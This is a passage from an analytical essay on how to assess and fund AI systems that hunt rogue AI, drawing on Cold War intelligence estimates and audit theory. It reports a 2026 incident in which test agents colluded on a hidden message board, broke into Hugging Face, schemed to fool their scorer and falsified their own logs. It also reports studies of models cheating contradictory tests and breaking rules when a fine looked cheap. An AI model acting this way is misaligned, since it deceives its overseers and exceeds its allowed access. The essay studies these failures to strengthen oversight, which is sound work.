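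Planting ordinary programs that merely look odd would show how often the enforcer raises false alarms. An enforcer might respond to a convincing test case by shutting down a hospital's network, so someone with the authority to stop the enforcer has to know where the test cases are.

### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor's funding matters most if it depends on the answer. The budget-holder should fix the fee before the work starts and choose who gets the next contract without consulting the enforcer or its vendor. A security company that also sells protection against rogue AI would gain from a high estimate. So might a body that only assesses rogue AI, because it would have no purpose if the threat went away. A general audit office would be under less pressure because it has other work. An agency that competes with the enforcer for money would gain from a low estimate, so the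 budget-holder should not treat it as neutral either.

The assessor has to be able to decide what to inspect. If it asks the enforcer for "relevant records", the enforcer chooses what it sees. The assessor should be able to copy original logs, examine machines without notice and interview the people who operate the enforcer. If contracts or privacy rules put some networks out of reach, the report should state what share of all networks they make up, since the estimate does not apply to them.

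Staff and tools are harder to keep separate. The people who know most about rogue AI have often worked for the companies that build enforcers and may hope to work there again. The budget-holder could exclude anyone with a current financial interest and require assessors to wait before taking jobs at those companies, but excluding everyone with past connections might leave nobody competent. The assessor's AI model also needs testing on cases with known answers, because a model from another developer can be independent but bad at the job.

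The enforcer and its vendor can correct factual mistakes in the report and publish a reply, but only the assessor should decide how the findings are worded. Some passages may need to stay secret, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion accepted when they gave OpenAI redaction rights. It would be safer to give those rights to someone who doesn't benefit from the cuts, and to have the public version state how much was removed and whether it would change the conclusion.

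### Paying for second sensors and keeping secrets

The assessor can estimate a total without a full second set of sensors, which might cost nearly as much as the enforcer's own. In the example, a search half the size that found 30 instances, 24 of them on the list, would raise the standard error only from 37 to about 39. Thoroughly searching a random sample of networks for a few weeks each year could therefore be enough. A small search is less useful for finding rare or well-hidden systems, so some of the savings should pay for a few sensors that work differently from the enforcer's.

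The earlier example of network patrols gives a rough idea of how much to spend on an assessment. Exaggerating the need by 20 percent reduced the budget-holder's net benefit by 200, and exaggerating it by 40 percent reduced it by 800. An assessment that cost 300 and fully corrected the error would leave the budget-holder 100 worse off in the first case and 500 better off in the second. Since the budget-holder doesn't know beforehand how large the exaggeration is, it could start with the cheaper step of checking 50 random entries, then pay for a separate search if many of them were false.

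Every additional person or system with access to the evidence increases the risk of a leak. Rogue systems could use a leaked list of sensors to avoid detection, and a test would be ruined if its cases leaked. The usual precautions are to have cleared staff work on secure premises and to keep the assessor's sensors secret from the enforcer's operators.

Conclusions can circulate more widely than the evidence for them. An American estimate of November 1961 on Soviet military thinking relied heavily on secret documents from the spy Oleg Penkovskiy. According to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter by the former intelligence estimator Raymond Garthoff, the drafters did not refer to the documents directly, so they could distribute the estimate without the restrictions that protected Penkovskiy. An assessor could likewise publish the total, the range and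 the number of cases checked, while sharing the detection methods with only a few cleared reviewers. Most readers would then have to trust those reviewers.

### The underestimates of the 1960s

An assessor with good access and no financial interest can still be badly wrong, and can be wrong in the reassuring direction. By late 1961, satellites had shown the missile gap to be false, and American analysts could count Soviet launchers fairly well. Garthoff reports that the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles leveled off at 209 launchers in 1963–65. It then grew to 1,371 by 1970. The National Intelligence Estimates raised their forecasts between 1964 and 1966 but remained far too low:

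| Year of estimate | Date forecast | Launchers forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The estimates of current Soviet strength in these years were accurate, but the forecasts failed because analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles would provide. No agency dissented from the 1964 estimate that the Soviet Union would not try to match the total American force, and later estimates repeated this for four years. Garthoff finds the assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already decided on more than 1,000 missiles.

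The agencies' budget interests do not explain the mistake. Garthoff considers the CIA the agency least influenced by institutional interest, yet its estimate was too low. The Air Force, which had greatly exaggerated in 1960, dissented from the 1964 forecast with a higher range of 600 to 900, which was also too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* calculates that the agencies underestimated deployments in the 1960s by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them in the previous decade, though the later error was much smaller as a share of the real force.

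In February 1960, analysts forecast far too many Soviet intercontinental missiles and too few medium-range ones, which could reach Europe but not the United States. They expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 medium-range launchers, but it built 709. Garthoff attributes this to analysts' habit of assuming that Soviet planners shared American priorities, since Americans worried most about missiles that could reach America. Discounting the forecasts for exaggeration would have improved the one for intercontinental missiles but made the one for medium-range missiles worse.

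By 1970 the estimators had become more cautious and gave three possible force sizes, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. The true figure fell within that range, but Garthoff calls the range too broad to be much use. An assessor can always protect itself from being wrong by giving a wide range, so a budget-holder should ask which part of the range is most likely and what evidence would narrow it.

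The procedure for counting rogue systems has the same weakness as the satellite counts, because it measures the threat on one day and a budget covers the next year. Repeating the count can reveal a trend, but small samples make trends hard to detect. If this year's estimate is 200 with a standard error of 37 and next year's is 260 with a standard error of 45, the increase of 60 has a standard error of about 58, so the threat could be growing quickly or not at all. An assessor needs larger samples to warn of growth than to catch a gross exaggeration, and it should keep its forecast separate from its count.

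### Team B

The low forecasts of the 1960s led to the best-known attempt to have outsiders correct American intelligence. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) gives its history. In August 1975 the chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, wrote to President Ford to propose a "competitive analysis" of Soviet strength. The board believed the official estimates had been too low. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to first study an estimate already in preparation. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

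The exercise produced three outside panels, together called Team B. Two assessed missile accuracy and air defense. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on Russia, assessed Soviet objectives and caused nearly all the controversy. It had access to the same data as the official estimators and twelve weeks to finish.

People who wanted a different answer from the official estimates helped choose Team B's panel on Soviet objectives and supplied its instructions. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the organizers had "deliberately selected" members who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel's task was to see whether the data could support a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates said, not whether they might be less so. CIA's *First Meeting of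 Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes handed out a letter at the meeting from a member of the advisory board, explaining the purpose of the exercise.

The panel was not independent of the armed services either. Its advisers included a serving Air Force general, its main members included a retired one, and the head of Air Force intelligence briefed it. Air Force intelligence had been arguing since the missile gap that Soviet leaders wanted decisive superiority.

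Team B came to the same conclusion. It accused the official estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It also said the estimators relied too much on photographs and other technical data and neglected what Soviet leaders said and wrote. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

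The charge of mirror-imaging had some merit, given the forecasts of the 1960s, but the panel's own predictions were mostly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235. According to Garthoff, the panel also overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile defense that never appeared. It saw no sign that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet forces, even though Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and would not raise it for nine years. Anyone can check the bomber figures, but Garthoff's judgment that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong deserves some caution, because he was defending the work of his former colleagues.

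Team B treated a lack of evidence about Soviet submarine detection as a sign of concealment. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to detect submarines other than by sound, but American intelligence had not found a working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that some systems might already be in use. The Strategic Air Command had made the same error in its earlier claims about missiles in barn silos.

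The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union, judged that outside review was legitimate but that the makeup of the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. The official side had also weakened the debate by sending fairly junior analysts to face famous opponents. The two technical panels did better, with real give-and-take between the sides, probably because evidence could settle more of their disagreements. That is a reason to ask an assessor of an AI enforcer how many rogue systems there are and what they can do, and to be more skeptical of its views on what those systems want.

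Details of the exercise also leaked to the press in what the committee called "garbled and one-sided form". The committee never found out who leaked them. A selective leak of a frightening draft could raise an AI enforcer's budget before anyone had seen the finished assessment.

Three senators added separate views, and they disagreed about whether a one-sided panel can be useful. Gary Hart thought the exercise was camouflage for an effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He noted that the armed services already took part in the official estimates and could record their dissent. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that critics are supposed to disagree with the people they criticize. In 1962, he argued, it would have been sensible to fill a similar panel on the missile gap errors with people who had doubted the gap. Malcolm Wallop argued that nobody can judge an estimate by its procedure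 alone, since its quality depends above all on its accuracy. He wanted separate teams to make the best case for each position.

Moynihan's point is good when the earlier error is known and the new panel only has to explain it. It is weaker when the panel also has to estimate the present threat, because an estimator's past errors don't show whether its current estimate is too high or too low. Garthoff says the official estimates of the later 1970s generally overstated the Soviet threat. If so, Team B was pushing to raise estimates that were already too high. The committee recommended that future panels be "broadly representative" and that whoever commissions them supervise them more closely. Wallop's competing teams could also work, as long as one of them had to argue that the threat was smaller than reported.

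Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, though it strengthened the military agencies' dissents on Soviet aims and made some of the CIA's language more equivocal. Some later estimates of particular weapons moved closer to the panel's view, but Garthoff attributes the change to new evidence. The panel had reinterpreted data that the official estimators already had. It had no sensors of its own, so neither side could show the other to be wrong until years later, when it was clear whether the bombers had been built.

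## A 2026 test case: investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Outsiders have used AI to assess rogue AI in at least one real case. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They published their report on 26 August. The case can't show whether an AI system would exaggerate to win a larger budget, because no budget was at stake. But the investigators had to rely on AI to learn what other AI systems had done, as the people who set an AI enforcer's budget would, and they recorded the AI's mistakes.

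### The attack

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

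Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this, but the agents expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained that way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how it worked.

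The agents were therefore responding to a rule that nobody was enforcing. An enforcer could make a similar mistake about its funding. A budget-holder that fixes an enforcer's compute should also check whether the enforcer expects the amount to stay fixed.

### How three people examined 1,300 transcripts

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts alone held roughly as much text as 10,000 novels, according to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026).

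Three people could not read all that, so they gave most of the work to AI analysts running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts searched the full set of transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents with no benefit to themselves. They rated each example's importance from 1 to 5 and wrote reports on their findings. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. The analysis covered less than a week of activity and cost roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied.

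Extra computing capacity helped only up to a point. The investigators found it very useful when OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. But the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and frequently failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had no time to read much of the output from several searches. An enforcer that asked for more compute to analyze evidence would run into the same shortage of human reading time if people had to check its conclusions.

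The investigators also estimated how much of the evidence they had. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They drew messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

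OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any use of the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. With a sample that small, true coverage could be as low as about 95 percent, still far above the earlier 30 percent. The method worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It could not detect agents that communicated elsewhere, although other searches suggested that such agents accounted for only a small share of the traffic.

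The fuller records made the incident look worse. After the second visit, the investigators were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the new transcripts, they could reconstruct how the agents had divided up large projects. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the false entries they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

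### Which way the AI analysts erred

One agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository and disguised it as routine diagnostics. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the episode and suggested that the first analyst might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from "the board". "The board" was the message board where the other agents were planning the attack. Albergotti compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

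Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They worried that its summaries were too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. They also worried about the opposite error, that the analysts might have exaggerated how skilled and well coordinated the agents were. The evidence for leniency is better, because the researchers could point to a specific case.

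Their account mentions several other errors, which did not all push the same way:

| Error in the AI analysis | How it made the incident look |
|---|---|
| Failed to make clear that a disguised code change was malicious | Less serious |
| Missed some transcripts that agents had partly falsified | Less serious |
| Found 10 cases of agents considering a warning to humans, of which only 3 to 6 were real | Less serious |
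| Counted about 110,000 board messages, probably well above the true number | More serious |
| Left a large amount of data out of a draft chart | Unclear |
| Invented differences between two sets of transcripts | Unclear |

The investigators expect that there were other errors they didn't catch. They thought a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, though no human could have covered the material in six days.

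The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have detected it. The model had taken part in the incident, and they thought that reading transcripts full of collusion might make it more likely to collude. Poor judgment could explain the known errors just as well, since an analyst that reads millions of words of an agent's justifications may come to accept them. Different instructions produced somewhat better results, which is consistent with poor judgment but does not rule out lying.

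### Leniency and inflation

The case is a good reason not to assume that every AI system asked about rogue AI will exaggerate the threat. GPT-5.6 Sol had no apparent stake in the answer, and it tended to excuse the agents' behavior. An enforcer built on a similar model might initially understate the threat, and a budget-holder that automatically discounted its reports would then increase the error.

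Human staff underreacted too. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later, on 11 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack.

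The case is much weaker evidence about an enforcer whose budget depends on its findings. The investigators, not the AI analysts, asked OpenAI for more capacity, and there is no sign that the analysts expected to gain anything from an alarming answer. In the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models raised their figures when their instructions favored a higher result. A model could easily play down misconduct when it has no stake in the answer and overstate it when it would gain from a higher figure. If an enforcer normally reported 80 percent of the true threat and the prospect of more compute raised its estimate by a quarter, its report would be accurate by accident, and removing the incentive would make it less accurate.

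An enforcer could also be lenient about rogue agents' motives while overestimating their abilities. If both of the investigators' fears were justified, GPT-5.6 Sol did this. The estimate of ability probably matters more for a compute budget, since a skilled and well-coordinated opponent takes a lot of compute to stop whatever its intentions. A budget-holder should therefore ask for separate accounts of rogue systems' abilities and their conduct, and check both.

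It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol was lenient because the agents resembled it. The AI analysts in the investigators' account all came from the GPT-5.6 family, and the agents came from the same developer, so the case offers no comparison across developers. An experimenter could test this by having models from several developers assess the same transcript passages that human experts have already judged. If resemblance is the cause, an enforcer might understate the danger from its own developer's systems while judging other systems correctly.

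Albergotti concluded that society has invested far too little in tools for monitoring AI, and that the necessary spending might require government support. He may be right, but the weakness of AI monitors does not by itself justify buying more compute for them. In this inquiry, human readers and better-tested analysts would probably have helped more than raising the token limit again.

### Who controlled the inquiry

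The inquiry was only partly independent by the standards of the previous section. METR accepted the credits but, following its policy, took no fee. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded similar behavior during training in May and the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behavior.

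METR had asked for more shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers be able to run the models involved, interview staff, see complete transcripts and search the training data. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR's investigators talked in some depth with nine researchers and eventually received nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

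OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. But they were free to describe the terms of the inquiry, and they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. These terms look somewhat better than those for METR (2025), an earlier review of OpenAI's safety experiments on the model gpt-oss-120b. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit that post to OpenAI for approval.

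Critics argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation can edit it. OpenAI could also refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked what they wrote. Critics also objected to letting a model that had taken part in the incident analyze the evidence, because this method would fail in the case that mattered most, where AI systems really were conspiring. Some wanted a public body like the one that investigates plane crashes in the United States, with a legal right to the evidence and control over its own report.

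In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues concede part of this case. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that these concerns affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They do not identify which decisions were affected, so readers cannot correct for the influence. They defend the arrangement by saying that early access is very valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming with its data.

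Pressure of this kind would normally push a report toward understating the problem, but the investigators published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes a post in which Cotra went further, writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Critics of METR could also see a bias toward alarm here, since it exists to assess dangerous AI. Cotra's estimate depends on the goals and abilities future agents might have, so it is much harder to check than the number of agents on the board.

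The investigators' right to describe gaps in their evidence gave them some leverage. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if they could explain what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it because assembling the data would take a long time. In their next draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then confirmed this, invited them back and supplied most of what they wanted. An assessor with no legal power to demand records can at least insist on publishing an estimate of how much it has seen.

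### How OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers a longer period, from May to 19 July, and draws partly on the outside inquiry. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI and the outside investigators give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. The investigators had AI analysts classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts judged that the main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 percent of them, and obtaining solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30 percent. Most had both motives, with 97 showing interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, but the agents' behavior supports them, since many could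 already produce their flags. Platformer corrected its earlier coverage on this point. The difference affects how serious the incident looks, because an agent that studies how to mislead its grader is closer to undermining human oversight than one that copies an answer.

The two accounts also differ about the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors, whereas the investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate record, but neither account explains the difference. A budget-holder should ask to see one of the disputed entries in every log that should contain it.

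OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. Its parts were not rare, though the combination may have been. OpenAI's review found that agents had used improvised message boards during training, and that one training run had increasingly led them to probe off-limits systems because doing so sometimes earned a reward. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that the safeguards in its commercial products would greatly reduce such behavior. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion because it sells those products, while an AI enforcer that wanted more compute would have an interest in concluding that the safeguards are inadequate.

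Both accounts found little evidence that the agents tried to hide from humans, as opposed to automated checks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both relied on OpenAI's records and on AI to search them. The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is much stronger. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and its investigation had separately found the address of an OpenAI server.

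## Setting the budget: audits, penalties and decisions under uncertainty

A budget-holder that cannot check everything an AI enforcer reports can still audit some of its claims and penalize exaggeration. Models of auditing give a rough idea of how frequent the audits and how large the penalties would have to be to deter exaggeration. Some requests will be too urgent to audit first, so the budget-holder will have to decide how much compute to grant while the threat is still uncertain.

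### Banks's model of budgets and audits

The political scientist Jeffrey Banks added audits to the theory of agency budgets in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989). In his model, only the agency knows what its service costs. The agency requests a budget, and the legislature can accept the request, reject it, or pay for an audit that reveals the true cost. Because the legislature decides after seeing the request, it audits only when it expects to save at least as much as the audit costs.

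A legislature in this position cannot keep an agency completely honest. If the agency never exaggerated, audits would find nothing and the legislature would stop paying for them. The agency could then exaggerate safely, so the likely result is some exaggeration and some auditing.

The earlier patrol example can show how much exaggeration is possible, although these figures are not Banks's. Suppose the true need is 100 in ordinary years and 120 in bad years, and that half of all years are bad. With honest reports, the budgets are 2,400 and 3,600. An enforcer that reports 120 in an ordinary year gains 1,200, and the budget-holder loses 200 in net benefit. If an audit costs 50, it is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of the high reports are false. The enforcer can therefore exaggerate in one ordinary year out of three. Over six years, the budget-holder would see four high reports, three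 of them true.

Cheaper audits would reduce the exaggeration. If an audit cost 20, the enforcer could exaggerate in only one ordinary year out of nine before audits became worthwhile. A heavier penalty would leave the share of false reports unchanged, because the budget-holder could audit less often and deter the enforcer equally well.

The solution is for the budget-holder to bind itself to audit a fixed share of reports, even in years when it expects to find nothing. It could do this by giving an audit office its own funding and a legal duty to carry out the audits.

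The budget-holder could also try rewarding the enforcer for honest reports. Claar (1998), in *An Incentive-Compatibility Approach to the Problem of Monitoring a Bureaucrat*, worked out how a sponsor could get a bureau to report its true costs without audits. The bureau must do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying, so the sponsor pays more per unit than the unit costs. The terms are worse for threat reports. A budget maximizer that can get 3,600 by reporting a bad year will report an ordinary one only if that also brings 3,600, so the budget-holder saves nothing by learning the truth.

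### How often to audit

Let *G* be what the enforcer gains from an exaggeration that nobody catches, *F* what it loses if an audit catches it, and *p* the chance of an audit. Exaggerating brings *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*. Honesty is at least as good when *pF* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *F*).

In the patrol example, overstating the need by 20 percent gains the enforcer 1,200. If the worst penalty is the loss of its whole honest budget of 2,400, the budget-holder has to audit 1,200/3,600 of the reports, or one in three. If audits catch only 80 percent of exaggerations, it has to audit about 42 percent, since 0.8 × 0.42 is about a third. Larger exaggerations need more audits:

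| Need overstated by | Gain | Audit rate if audits catch everything | Audit rate if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 33% | 42% |
| 40% | 2,400 | 50% | 63% |

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a more general version for a funder that can commit in advance. Applicants claim to belong to a category, each category brings a different payment, and the funder announces how often it will audit each kind of claim. When the penalty is the loss of the entire payment, their formula gives the same rates as the table. They also show that, under certain assumptions, the funder gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting its audit rates, so a budget-holder could publish its rates beforehand. However, their model assumes many applicants who are individually insignificant, and a single enforcer with most of the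 budget would not fit that assumption.

The formula works only if the enforcer believes it would face the penalty *F*. It might reasonably doubt that anyone would take away its whole budget, because that would leave the networks unguarded. If the largest believable penalty is a tenth of the budget, or 240, the required audit rate rises to 83 percent. If audits also catch only 80 percent of exaggerations, even auditing every report would not be enough.

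Demanding raw evidence can make up for some of this. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same kind of inequality to language-model agents and includes the cost of preparing each report. If faking a consistent set of logs costs the enforcer 300 more than handing over the real ones, the required audit rate in the main example falls from a third to a quarter. (The inequality as published has the sign of this cost difference reversed, but the payoffs it starts from give the result here.)

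Auditors can also check a random sample of the entries in each report. If the enforcer reached its 20 percent exaggeration by inventing entries, one entry in six is false, and a sample of three has a 42 percent chance of including at least one false entry. But an honest enforcer makes mistakes too, so a single false entry cannot justify taking away a year's compute. In a sample of 50, an honest enforcer with an ordinary error rate of 5 percent would average two or three false entries, while the one that invented entries would average about eight. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish the two before anyone imposes a penalty.

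### What counts as a penalty for an AI

A human official may fear a fine or losing their job. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how such penalties would deter them. Developers could build in these values, but an agent that valued money would have a conflict of interest with the people it serves, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

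Taking away compute can deter only an enforcer that values compute, which is also the kind with a reason to exaggerate. The audit rate needed to deter it doesn't depend on how strongly it values compute, because a weaker desire shrinks the gain from exaggerating and the penalty in the same proportion. An enforcer that exaggerates out of a habit learned in training may not respond to the prospect of losing compute, in which case the budget-holder would have to retrain or replace it.

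Replacing enforcers that exaggerate can reduce exaggeration even if it deters none of them. Suppose a budget-holder runs many enforcers of different designs, half of which exaggerate, and audits catch a third of the exaggerators each year. If the budget-holder replaces those caught with new designs, half of which also exaggerate, the exaggerating share falls from 50 percent to about 24 percent in four years. But the survivors will include the exaggerators best at getting past audits, and the threat of replacement gives any enforcer that cares about its own continuation a reason to hide evidence.

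The company that sells the enforcer is easier to punish, because it does value money and can lose more than one year's payment. Das and colleagues mention that China's export control authority can fine unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. If a vendor faced a fine of five times a 3,600 contract, auditing one report in 15 would be enough to cancel a gain of 1,200. The vendor might then tune its enforcer to report too little, to avoid the fine.

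Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models respond to the prospect of an audit. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its runs. In half the runs, they told the models that a human auditor would review every file change. This warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. It mentioned no penalty, so the result is better evidence about the effect of being watched than about the effect of a threatened loss.

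Ozer and Nti had much more success with a different sentence, which said that the specification took priority over the tests. Cheating disappeared in all 280 runs, including runs of two further models. The sentence removed a contradiction in the models' instructions. The honesty instruction in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues had done almost nothing, perhaps because it left in place another instruction that favored a higher figure. A budget-holder should therefore look for contradictions in an enforcer's instructions before relying on penalties. For example, an enforcer told to "report accurately" and "secure the resources the mission needs" has two instructions that can conflict.

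Naming a penalty can reduce compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that large orders must go to suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the rule was stated as a plain requirement, ten models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, but five models did not change.

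Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where a fine for late pickup led more parents to come late because they treated it as a price. The models calculated correctly, since an unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less on average than paying $2,400 for certain. The fine would also have fallen on the company, so the experiment shows how models reason about a penalty, not whether a penalty on the models themselves would deter them. A budget-holder that announces a penalty should still make sure that exaggeration brings no expected gain at the announced audit rate, and should state that accuracy is required whatever the penalty.

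Auditors may learn more from an enforcer's reasoning than from its reports. In Ozer and Nti's study, the three models that cheated recognized the contradiction in their reasoning in 95 percent of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. Okamoto and colleagues found that the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations. Auditors may lose this source of evidence if enforcers learn that auditors read their reasoning and penalize what they find.

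### How audits can silence true alarms

If an enforcer earns one point for each true alarm and loses nine for each false one, it does best to raise an alarm only when it is more than 90 percent sure. An enforcer that suspects 100 systems, each with a 60 percent chance of being rogue, will then report none and miss about 60 rogue systems.

Asking the enforcer for probabilities helps because they can be scored in a way that rewards honesty. Under a Brier score, the enforcer's penalty is the square of the difference between the probability it stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the system is rogue and 0 if it isn't. If a system has a 60 percent chance of being rogue, the average penalty is 0.24 for saying "60 percent", 0.40 for saying "100 percent" and 0.60 for saying "zero".

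That holds only if the enforcer cannot influence which cases the auditors check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with models that had to say which parts of a question influenced their answers. Auditors tested some of these claims by changing the relevant part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed. The tests are noisy, so even an honest claim loses a little on average when someone checks it. If auditors concentrate on whatever the model calls important, the model can avoid the loss by calling nothing important.

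In simulations, an agent that maximized its score under this rule reported only 63 percent of the influences truthfully and reported the rest as zero. When it received a bonus for each reported influence, it began to claim influences that did not exist. The agent was completely honest when the audits did not depend on its report. Making 10 percent of the audits independent of the report, without adding any, restored honesty to about 98 percent.

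An enforcer would face the same temptation. Suppose auditors check half of the systems it reports and none of those it clears. If a system has a 60 percent chance of being rogue, the enforcer's average penalty is 0.12 (half of 0.24) for reporting that honestly and zero for clearing the system. Auditors would have to check more than a fifth of the cleared systems before clearing it became the worse choice, because a fifth of 0.60 is also 0.12. This share is larger than 10 percent because a single system is either rogue or not, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged three trials for each claim, which made an honest answer less likely to look wrong.

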